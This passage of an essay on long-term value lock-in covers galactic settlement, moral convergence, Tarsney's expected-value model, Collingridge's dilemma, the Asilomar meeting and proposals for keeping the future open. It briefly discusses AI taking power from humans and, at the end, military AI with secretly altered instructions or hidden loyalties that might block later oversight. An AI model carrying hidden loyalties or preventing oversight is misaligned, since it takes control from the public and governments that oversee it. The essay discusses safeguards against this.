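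Hanson adds that a power ruling the Earth would still meet alien competitors in about a billion years. He bases this on a theory he published with three colleagues in 2021. Humanity seems to have appeared early in the history of the universe, and they explain this by supposing that expanding civilisations will eventually fill the universe, leaving no room for latecomers.

The billion-year figure is very uncertain. According to a 2018 analysis by Anders Sandberg and colleagues, plausible estimates of how often intelligent civilisations arise differ by more than 200 orders of magnitude. The possibility of meeting aliens is a good reason not to call lock-in eternal, but it offers little comfort to anyone living under it. Even if Hanson is right, a regime that lasted a billion years would last 200,000 times as long as written history so far.

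### Settlements light years apart

A civilisation spread across the galaxy could not be governed like a country. People in a settlement 1,000 light years from Earth would wait 2,000 years for Earth to answer a question. Two settlements that began with the same values would face different problems, and their values could diverge long before anyone noticed.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman would give every expedition the same stored goals, so that no settlement would have to ask Earth for instructions. But the required reliability is much harder to achieve across a whole galaxy. Suppose people settle all of the Milky Way's roughly 200 billion stars, and each settlement has a one in ten million chance per year of abandoning the original values. A single government with that rate would have a 90% chance of keeping those values for a million years, but across the galaxy about 20,000 settlements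 would abandon them in the first year.

Whether this matters depends on whether the breakaway settlements can conquer their neighbours. If every settlement can easily defend itself, about 90% of them will still have the original values after a million years, so the founders will have determined most of what happens in the galaxy. If the breakaway settlements can conquer others, the most successful conquerors will spread, and the founders' values may survive only where they help in war.

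Distance also makes early mistakes harder to correct. A reformer who persuaded everyone on Earth would have changed only one of 200 billion settlements. The others would eventually hear about it, but they might have instructions to ignore such messages. Space settlement could therefore make it easier for people to change course locally but almost impossible for the civilisation to do so as a whole.

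### Would people come to agree anyway?

Early choices matter less if different groups would eventually want the same things. Suppose either the United States or China will dominate the world, and there is an 80% chance that long reflection would lead both to the same values. Which country wins would then matter about a fifth as much as if they were certain to disagree.

Some evidence suggests that moral views can converge. In 1750 slavery was legal in most of the world, and in 1981 Mauritania became the last country to abolish it. But countries did not reach this agreement independently. Britain used its navy and many treaties to suppress the slave trade, and a different dominant power might have used its influence differently.

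*Convergence and Compromise*, a 2025 Forethought essay by Fin Moorhouse and Will MacAskill, examines whether moral agreement could lead to a very good future. According to MacAskill's summary, agreement would make this easy only if future decision-makers avoided all major moral mistakes, wanted to promote good outcomes, and were able to do so. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that only a narrow range of likely futures would achieve most of what is possible, and that we are very unlikely to reach a nearly ideal future by default.

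People can hit a narrow target if they are aiming for it. *Convergence and Compromise* uses the example of aircraft. Very few ways of shaping metal produce a machine that flies, but aircraft are common because engineers were trying to build them. The comparison is encouraging, but engineers could tell that a design was bad when the aircraft failed to take off. Moral reformers often lack such clear feedback, so a society can make a moral mistake for centuries without noticing.

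Moorhouse and MacAskill think partial agreement combined with trade is more promising. Suppose one group cares mainly about protecting nature on Earth and another wants to create as many happy lives as possible in distant galaxies. The first could keep the Earth and the second could take the galaxies, so both would get most of what they wanted. The outcome might be much the same whichever group started out stronger, provided neither could ignore the other. Trade would help less if the groups' aims directly conflicted, for example if one wanted to punish people the other wanted to protect.

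The possibility that people will eventually converge on the same views is a serious objection to the claim that many early choices matter, but it depends on people being free to reflect. A dictator might see that his rule is wrong and not care. A zealot who had made himself permanently certain of his religion could read every opposing argument without changing his mind. If people would eventually agree unless someone stopped them from thinking, the choice of whether to stop them could have enormous consequences.

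### What cancels an early effect?

Reversal, competition and convergence all limit how long an early choice makes a difference. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2023), the philosopher Christian Tarsney combines such limits in one mathematical model. He asks whether trying to improve the far future can do more expected good than helping people now, given how hard it is to predict lasting effects.

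Tarsney's example is a donor with $1 million. Spending it on public health in poor countries would buy about 10,000 years of healthy life, which Tarsney counts as one unit of value. The donor could instead spend it on reducing the risk of human extinction. Tarsney uses the term "exogenous nullifying event" for any later event that makes the outcome the same whether or not the donor spent the money this way. One example is a later catastrophe that wipes out humanity anyway. Another is a new civilisation arising where humans had died out, because a civilisation would then exist with or without the donor's help.

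If people eventually settle other stars, the expected value of the spending is

EV = p × ∫₀ᵀ [vₑ + vₛ × n((t − tₗ) × s)] × e^(−rt) dt

Here t is the number of years after a starting point 1,000 years from now. The part in square brackets is the yearly benefit of having a civilisation at that time. Multiplying by e^(−rt) allows for the chance that a nullifying event has already happened.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value Tarsney uses at first |
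|---|---|---|
| p | Increase in the chance that civilisation survives the next 1,000 years | 2 in 100 trillion |
| vₑ | Yearly value of civilisation on Earth | 600,000 units |
| vₛ | Yearly value of civilisation around each settled star | 30,000 units |
| n | Number of stars within a given distance of Earth | about 200 billion in the Milky Way |
| s | Speed at which settlement spreads | a tenth of the speed of light |
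| tₗ | Start of settlement, measured from the starting point | 0 |
| T | Time after which the universe can't support intelligent life | 100 trillion years |
| r | Expected nullifying events per year | many different values |

Most of these values are deliberately unfavourable to work on the far future. Tarsney also considers a simpler model in which people never leave the solar system and civilisation ends within 500 million years.

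| Nullifying events per year (r) | Expected value if people settle other stars | Expected value if they stay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.0003 units | 0.00001 units |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.3 units | 0.0001 units |
| 1 in 100,000 | 33,000 units | 0.001 units |
| 1 in a million | 47 million units | 0.01 units |
| 1 in 100 million | 450 billion units | 1.2 units |

Work to prevent extinction is worth more than public health spending only if r is below about 1 in 7,400 per year if people settle other stars, or below about 1 in 83 million per year if they don't.

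The rate r matters so much because settlement spreads in every direction. While a civilisation is still expanding through the Milky Way, lasting ten times as long lets it reach about a thousand times as many stars. It also has ten times as long to enjoy them, so reducing r tenfold can increase the expected value about ten thousandfold.

Lasting effects on institutions and values are harder to establish than lasting effects on survival. The empires in Arbesman's study ended at a rate of about 0.45% a year, more than 30 times the higher of Tarsney's two thresholds. The thresholds would differ for a political reform, which has different costs and benefits, but Tarsney suspects that r, the rate at which later events cancel an effect, is also higher for such reforms because people can undo them fairly easily, or achieve them later if the first attempt fails.

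A reform has a lasting effect only if it is hard to reverse and was unlikely to happen later anyway. If reformers had won a limit on child labour in the mills in 1780, it would soon have stopped mattering for the second reason, because Parliament set one in 1802.

MacAskill's best reply is that AGI could make both conditions true. Nobody could repeal a reform protected by an AI-enforced constitution, or later introduce one that such a constitution excluded. Getting a reform into the constitution at the start would then matter far more than passing the child labour law twenty years early. This reply works only if AGI can keep institutions stable, which is the main point in dispute. The model can show how much depends on stability, but not how stable future institutions will be.

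Uncertainty about r also changes the result. Suppose r is equally likely to be 1% a year or one in a million a year. An effect would almost certainly last 10,000 years at the lower rate and has practically no chance of doing so at the higher one, so its overall chance is about 50%. If it instead faced a steady risk equal to the average of the two rates, about 0.5% a year, it would have practically no chance of lasting that long.

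Tarsney uses the same reasoning to argue that even people with strong doubts should take the far future seriously. Suppose someone gives a 1 in 1,000 chance to people settling other stars, and a further 1 in 1,000 chance to r being one in a million or less. Those two possibilities together still make the donation worth at least 47 units, far more than public health.

But nearly all of that value depends on the two unlikely assumptions being true and on the donation making the difference. With Tarsney's figure for p, the chance that all three conditions hold is about one in 50 quintillion. He doubts that anyone should base decisions on chances that small, but says philosophers haven't agreed on a good alternative. The worry is much less severe for someone who thinks settlement and stability are likely and that $1 million could raise the chance of survival by about one in ten million.

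### How much might this century settle?

Many people who expect the effects of their actions to fade make an exception for human extinction, because it is irreversible. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* responds that this century might also settle values, institutions and the division of resources indefinitely. MacAskill goes further and questions whether extinction is such a special case.

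He thinks that if humans died out but most other mammals survived, another species would more likely than not eventually build a civilisation. If none did, he puts the chance of aliens settling our part of the universe at around 50%. If both chances were even, there would be only about a one-in-four chance that our region stayed empty. Preventing human extinction would then mostly affect who lived there, so its long-term value would depend partly on whether humans would build a better civilisation than their replacements.

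MacAskill makes a similar point about AI taking power from humans. The AI systems would probably continue to build a civilisation of their own, so anyone who thinks this would be worse in the long run is already comparing two lasting civilisations. He sees no strong reason to accept that comparison while refusing to compare a world dominated by the United States with one dominated by China. This is a fair challenge to people who worry only about extinction and AI takeover. But it doesn't answer sceptics who doubt that we can predict any of these effects, and it doesn't show that the effects of choosing between two human governments would last as long as extinction.

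MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the future's value will fall by about a third this century. To see how large a change that is, suppose the future is equally likely to be good, with a value of 1, or bad, with a value of 0. The variance is then 0.25. If events by 2100 move the chance of a good future to either 79% or 21%, the variance falls to about 0.166, roughly a third lower. Events this century would have changed the odds greatly, but the less likely outcome would still have about a one-in-five chance.

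The expected variance would also fall by a third if there were a one in three chance that everything becomes permanently fixed by 2100 and a two in three chance that nothing does. So the estimate is compatible both with a future that gradually becomes more fixed and with one that becomes either completely fixed or not fixed at all.

MacAskill's estimate relies on AGI arriving this century, for which he cites a 90% chance from the forecasting site Metaculus, and on people then being able and willing to make their choices last. He doesn't derive the estimate from a measurement or a formal model. Someone who agreed with him about AGI but expected later people to undo most early decisions might put the reduction at 3%, and no existing data could show whose estimate was closer.

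## Could people at the time recognise such a choice and keep it open?

MacAskill may be right that events this century will do a lot to determine how good the future is, but people alive now could take advantage of this only if they recognised the important choices while they could still change them. The popes who tried to control printing started much too late, after presses had reached more than two hundred cities.

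The British historian of science David Collingridge thought this was the usual pattern. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), he argued that people can easily change a technology while it is new, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they find out, so much depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, describes Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 engineers could easily have changed how cars worked, but nobody could foresee smog or the effects of lead in petrol. Those effects are now obvious, but whole cities depend on cars.

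Collingridge didn't expect better forecasting to solve the problem, so he advised people to prefer decisions that are easy to correct, meaning that they can discover a mistake quickly and fix it at little cost. He accepted that this flexibility is usually expensive.

Croy replies that someone who can't foresee smog can't estimate the cost of watching for it, and so can't tell how much flexibility is worth keeping. Every decision closes some options and opens others, so keeping options open helps only if we have some idea which ones we will want. Croy thinks we often do. In 1990, for example, people could predict the effects of electric cars much better than anyone in 1908 could predict those of petrol cars.

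His objection is weaker against attempts to avoid lock-in, because people can sometimes see that a decision will be hard to reverse even if they don't know what will go wrong. People in 1908 didn't need to foresee smog to see the danger of, for example, granting one car company a permanent monopoly.

Such choices are harder to recognise long in advance. Garfinkel told Lempel and colleagues that he doubted whether someone working on computers in the 1950s or 1960s could have foreseeably influenced today's AI policies. People that early may not even have the right concepts. But he also saw an advantage in starting early, when few others are working on the problem and nobody has politicised it.

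### What Asilomar settled

The 1975 Asilomar meeting is a good test of Collingridge's argument because biologists tried to control recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, almost as soon as they could make it. Nobody had yet put the techniques to practical use when Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) wrote the *Summary statement of the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA molecules*.

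*The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015) traces the concern to 1972, when Paul Berg's laboratory joined DNA from a cancer-causing virus to DNA from *E. coli*. Berg planned to put the result into living *E. coli*, which is common in the human gut, but gave up the plan after another scientist, Bob Pollack, raised concerns. The following year, Herbert Boyer described at a conference a much easier method that could combine DNA from any two organisms, and scientists there voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to have the risks examined. They recognised the problem quickly, partly because they could name the experiments that worried them.

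The Asilomar meeting ended the pause that Berg and his colleagues had called for in 1974. Its recommendations set out four levels of precaution for different experiments, and a further class of experiments that nobody should do yet. The US National Institutes of Health made the resulting guidelines a condition of its grants. Companies followed them too, though the law did not require them to.

These decisions were easy to correct in Collingridge's sense. The participants expected biologists to keep revisiting the guidelines as evidence came in, and by 2015 the guidelines placed few limits on research. The meeting's effect on laboratory safety lasted longer. Safety had been poor because the field's rapid progress had attracted scientists with no training in handling microbes. Asilomar also gave biologists a procedure to imitate. *Trust in Science* describes how the debate about the gene-editing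 tool CRISPR–Cas9 went through the same stages: informal discussions, a published call for a ban, and then a large conference.

Other parts of the Asilomar approach have become outdated. For safety, it relied mainly on keeping engineered organisms inside the laboratory. An organiser of a later meeting points out in *Governance Frameworks for Biotechnologies Beyond Conventional Containment* that this doesn't necessarily work for crops or microbes that people intend to release.

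Asilomar's organisers deliberately left out military uses and the genetic engineering of humans. One of them, David Baltimore, says the participants spent little time on dangers more than five years away. So the conference is good evidence that experts can act early on a specific danger, but not that they can plan for the distant future.

The precautions' effectiveness is also hard to judge, because recombinant DNA turned out to be fairly safe. The specially weakened bacteria were hardier than their designers had believed. Grace imagines that organisms escape about once a month and that precautions halve the risk. Halving the risk would be very useful if the organisms caused stomach aches, but if a single escape could destroy civilisation, it would give the world only about one more month.

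*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, suggests that biologists could exercise so much control with so little knowledge because public bodies paid for much of the research and the researchers were a small, closely connected group. The article leaves open whether they judged the risk well or were just lucky. It puts AI in a harder category, because the term covers many different capabilities whose effects depend heavily on how people use them. The danger of political lock-in also depends on who has the technology and what they want, which are the kinds of question that the Asilomar organisers left off the agenda.

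### When is it worth waiting?

In 1974, the year of Berg's letter, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, explained why delay can be valuable before an irreversible choice. If we expect to learn more, choosing now means giving up the chance to use what we learn. A society that keeps an ancient forest can still clear it later, but can't get it back once it's cleared. Clearing it therefore has to bring enough extra benefit to make up for the lost option, even for someone who doesn't mind taking risks.

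Suppose a government is choosing permanent rules for a powerful new institution. If it acts now, it has a 60% chance of choosing well. A good choice is worth 100 and a bad one nothing, so acting now is worth 60 on average. Waiting reduces the value by 10 but raises the chance of a good choice to 90%, so it is worth 90 − 10 = 80 on average. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

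| Assumption | Value of acting now | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 60 | 80 |
| Waiting raises the chance of a good choice only to 70% | 60 | 60 |
| The government can correct a bad choice later, which makes it worth 80 | 92 | 88 |
| There is a 40% chance that someone else decides first, with a result worth 20 | 60 | 56 |

Waiting is therefore a good idea only if the government will learn enough, can't easily correct a mistake, and will probably still be the one to decide. In the last row, waiting is worth 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 20 = 56, if the 20 already allows for any loss from the delay. Acting now is better once the chance that someone else decides first exceeds one in three.

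Fear of this can also be self-fulfilling. Two governments that would both prefer to wait might each act early because they expect the other to. The biologists of 1974 had less of this problem because they lost little by waiting a few months and their colleagues all kept to the pause.

### Proposals for buying time

The most ambitious proposal is the long reflection, which Ord and MacAskill discuss. Humanity would first make itself safe from catastrophe and then work out what a good future would be before doing anything irreversible, such as spreading to other stars. MacAskill says in his 2022 book, as quoted in Hanson's *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, that this could be worth spending many centuries on. He also wants free speech and more political experiments, so that better ideas have a chance to spread.

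Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think lock-in could happen gradually. People who did not yet want to fix their values could make society stable in other ways, then become more confident about their values over hundreds of years. There might never be a definite moment of lock-in. But the same process could happen with only a small group in power, and everyone else would have to live with that group's conclusions.

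In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill makes more modest proposals, but he warns that he hasn't examined them in depth and that many may be misguided or even harmful.

He suggests that major new laws and institutions should expire unless people renew them, much as Jefferson wanted constitutions to. His example is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Its members started with interim agreements, began negotiating definitive ones after five years, and brought those into force four years later. Because the first terms were temporary, countries other than the United States were more willing to join. If AI made events move much faster, governments could have laws and institutions expire after a set amount of computation instead of a set number of years.

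An expiry date doesn't guarantee that anyone will reconsider the law. British income tax expires every year, and Parliament renews it each time. But the date matters when people can't agree, because a temporary law then lapses instead of staying in force as a permanent one would. This protection works only if the people in power can't ignore the date.

MacAskill also wants governments to delay large claims on resources in space. They could agree on limits that take effect once the space economy reaches 1% of the size of Earth's, or require international consent for any claim beyond the solar system. People can still make this choice easily, as engineers could with the car in 1908. Hardly any business would lose money from such a rule today, so its supporters might get it into a treaty without much opposition. MacAskill thinks officials don't discuss the subject seriously because they consider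 rapid settlement so unlikely. He expects that once they realise it is coming, they will have perhaps a few years before it happens.

His broadest proposal is to slow the intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems would rapidly make AI more capable. Slowing it would delay many important decisions at once. Governments could limit how many chips and power stations companies build each year, or require safety tests for any AI that helps to develop AI. A country well ahead of its rivals could also use its lead to slow down.

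Keeping such a choice open is difficult because each country or AI company may speed up for fear that its rivals will. MacAskill sees some hope, since few leaders would want an economy that doubled every six months, and each side's spies would probably discover cheating. He also argues that a guaranteed 80% of an enormous gain is much better than an 80% chance of all of it.

### A power strong enough to keep the future open

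Some of these proposals might create the danger they are meant to prevent. MacAskill warns that relying on one leading country or one joint project could leave a single body with enormous power. He therefore prefers versions that divide power among several companies, allied democracies, or all countries.

The problem is more serious over very long periods. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman accept that some stability may be necessary to rule out bad lock-in permanently. A safeguard that had to work for a million years would need to be as reliable as the regimes it was meant to prevent.

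In his 2022 book, MacAskill described a "lock-in paradox", in which people need to lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. He thought leaving cultures to compete freely would not keep the future open, because the ones with the most military power would suppress the rest. He also suggested international rules to stop any country from becoming too populous.

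Hanson replies that a central power strong enough to limit competition between nations, or to run a long reflection, might itself lock in everyone's values. He expects values to converge much faster under such a power than under competition. He also suspects that many people support such regulation because they believe they already know the best values and fear those values would lose in competition. He thinks more deliberation probably wouldn't hurt, but doubts that expert deliberation has changed values much in the past.

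Suppose the chance of a bad permanent order this century is 30% without a strong international authority. Creating one reduces the risk from other causes to 5%, but adds a 20% chance that somebody captures the authority and uses it to impose such an order. The total risk is then 1 − 0.95 × 0.8, or 24%, so creating the authority is somewhat safer. If the chance of capture is 30%, the total is 33.5%, and not creating it is safer. Nobody can estimate the chance of capture accurately enough to distinguish these cases.

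Hanson's objection is strong against a world authority with its own army, but much weaker against an expiry date or a clause in a space treaty. But such modest measures probably wouldn't stop a powerful government determined to ignore them.

### Fixed rules with a way to change them

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest, as a compromise, an institution that is stable against everything except a few approved sources of change, such as voting or moral reflection. Germany's 1949 constitution is a limited version. Two-thirds majorities in both chambers can amend most of it, but no majority can lawfully abolish democracy or the protection of human dignity. In 1933 the German parliament had voted by a two-thirds majority to let Hitler's government make laws without it, after the police had arrested many of the deputies who would have voted against.

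| What can change the order | What stays fixed | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The founders' goals | The founders' mistakes become permanent |
| Voting | The voting system and who may vote | New kinds of voter take control, or have no say at all |
| Moral reflection | The method and who takes part | The method excludes the arguments that would improve it |
| Renewal at set dates | The dates and the way to renew | Renewal becomes routine, or rulers ignore the dates |

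A permanent voting system needs a permanent rule about who can vote. If most future beings are digital, as MacAskill expects, their numbers could grow very quickly. If they had votes, a company that made ten billion of them would control 56% of an electorate that also included eight billion humans. Without votes for digital beings, most of the population might permanently be the property of a minority. Founders who fixed the rule early would decide the question before anyone understood it well.

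Voting systems can also be hard to change. MacAskill points out that many countries still let each voter choose only one candidate and elect whoever gets the most votes, although decades of research have suggested better systems. Changing the system would change who has power, so those who benefit from the current one tend to resist. If machines enforced a constitution, the voting system it set out could last much longer than it deserved to.

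It may be safer to protect moral reflection. MacAskill argues that a somewhat mistaken method of moral reasoning might correct itself, while people or machines with somewhat mistaken values are more likely to preserve them. This is persuasive for mistakes that the method allows people to question. But a council that accepted only arguments from scripture could reflect for centuries without considering the arguments against relying on scripture.

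Any of these arrangements might use much of the same machinery as a permanent dictatorship. For example, the AI systems that controlled the army could have instructions to obey the result of every election, but a ruler who secretly changed those instructions could make them obey one person instead. MacAskill suggests buying military AI from several suppliers, having several branches of government oversee it, and testing the systems for hidden loyalties. Governments would need to do this before they handed over control, because the systems might prevent it afterwards. Unlike the smog that cars would cause, which people in 1908 couldn't have described, this danger can already be described, and precautions are still fairly easy to take.
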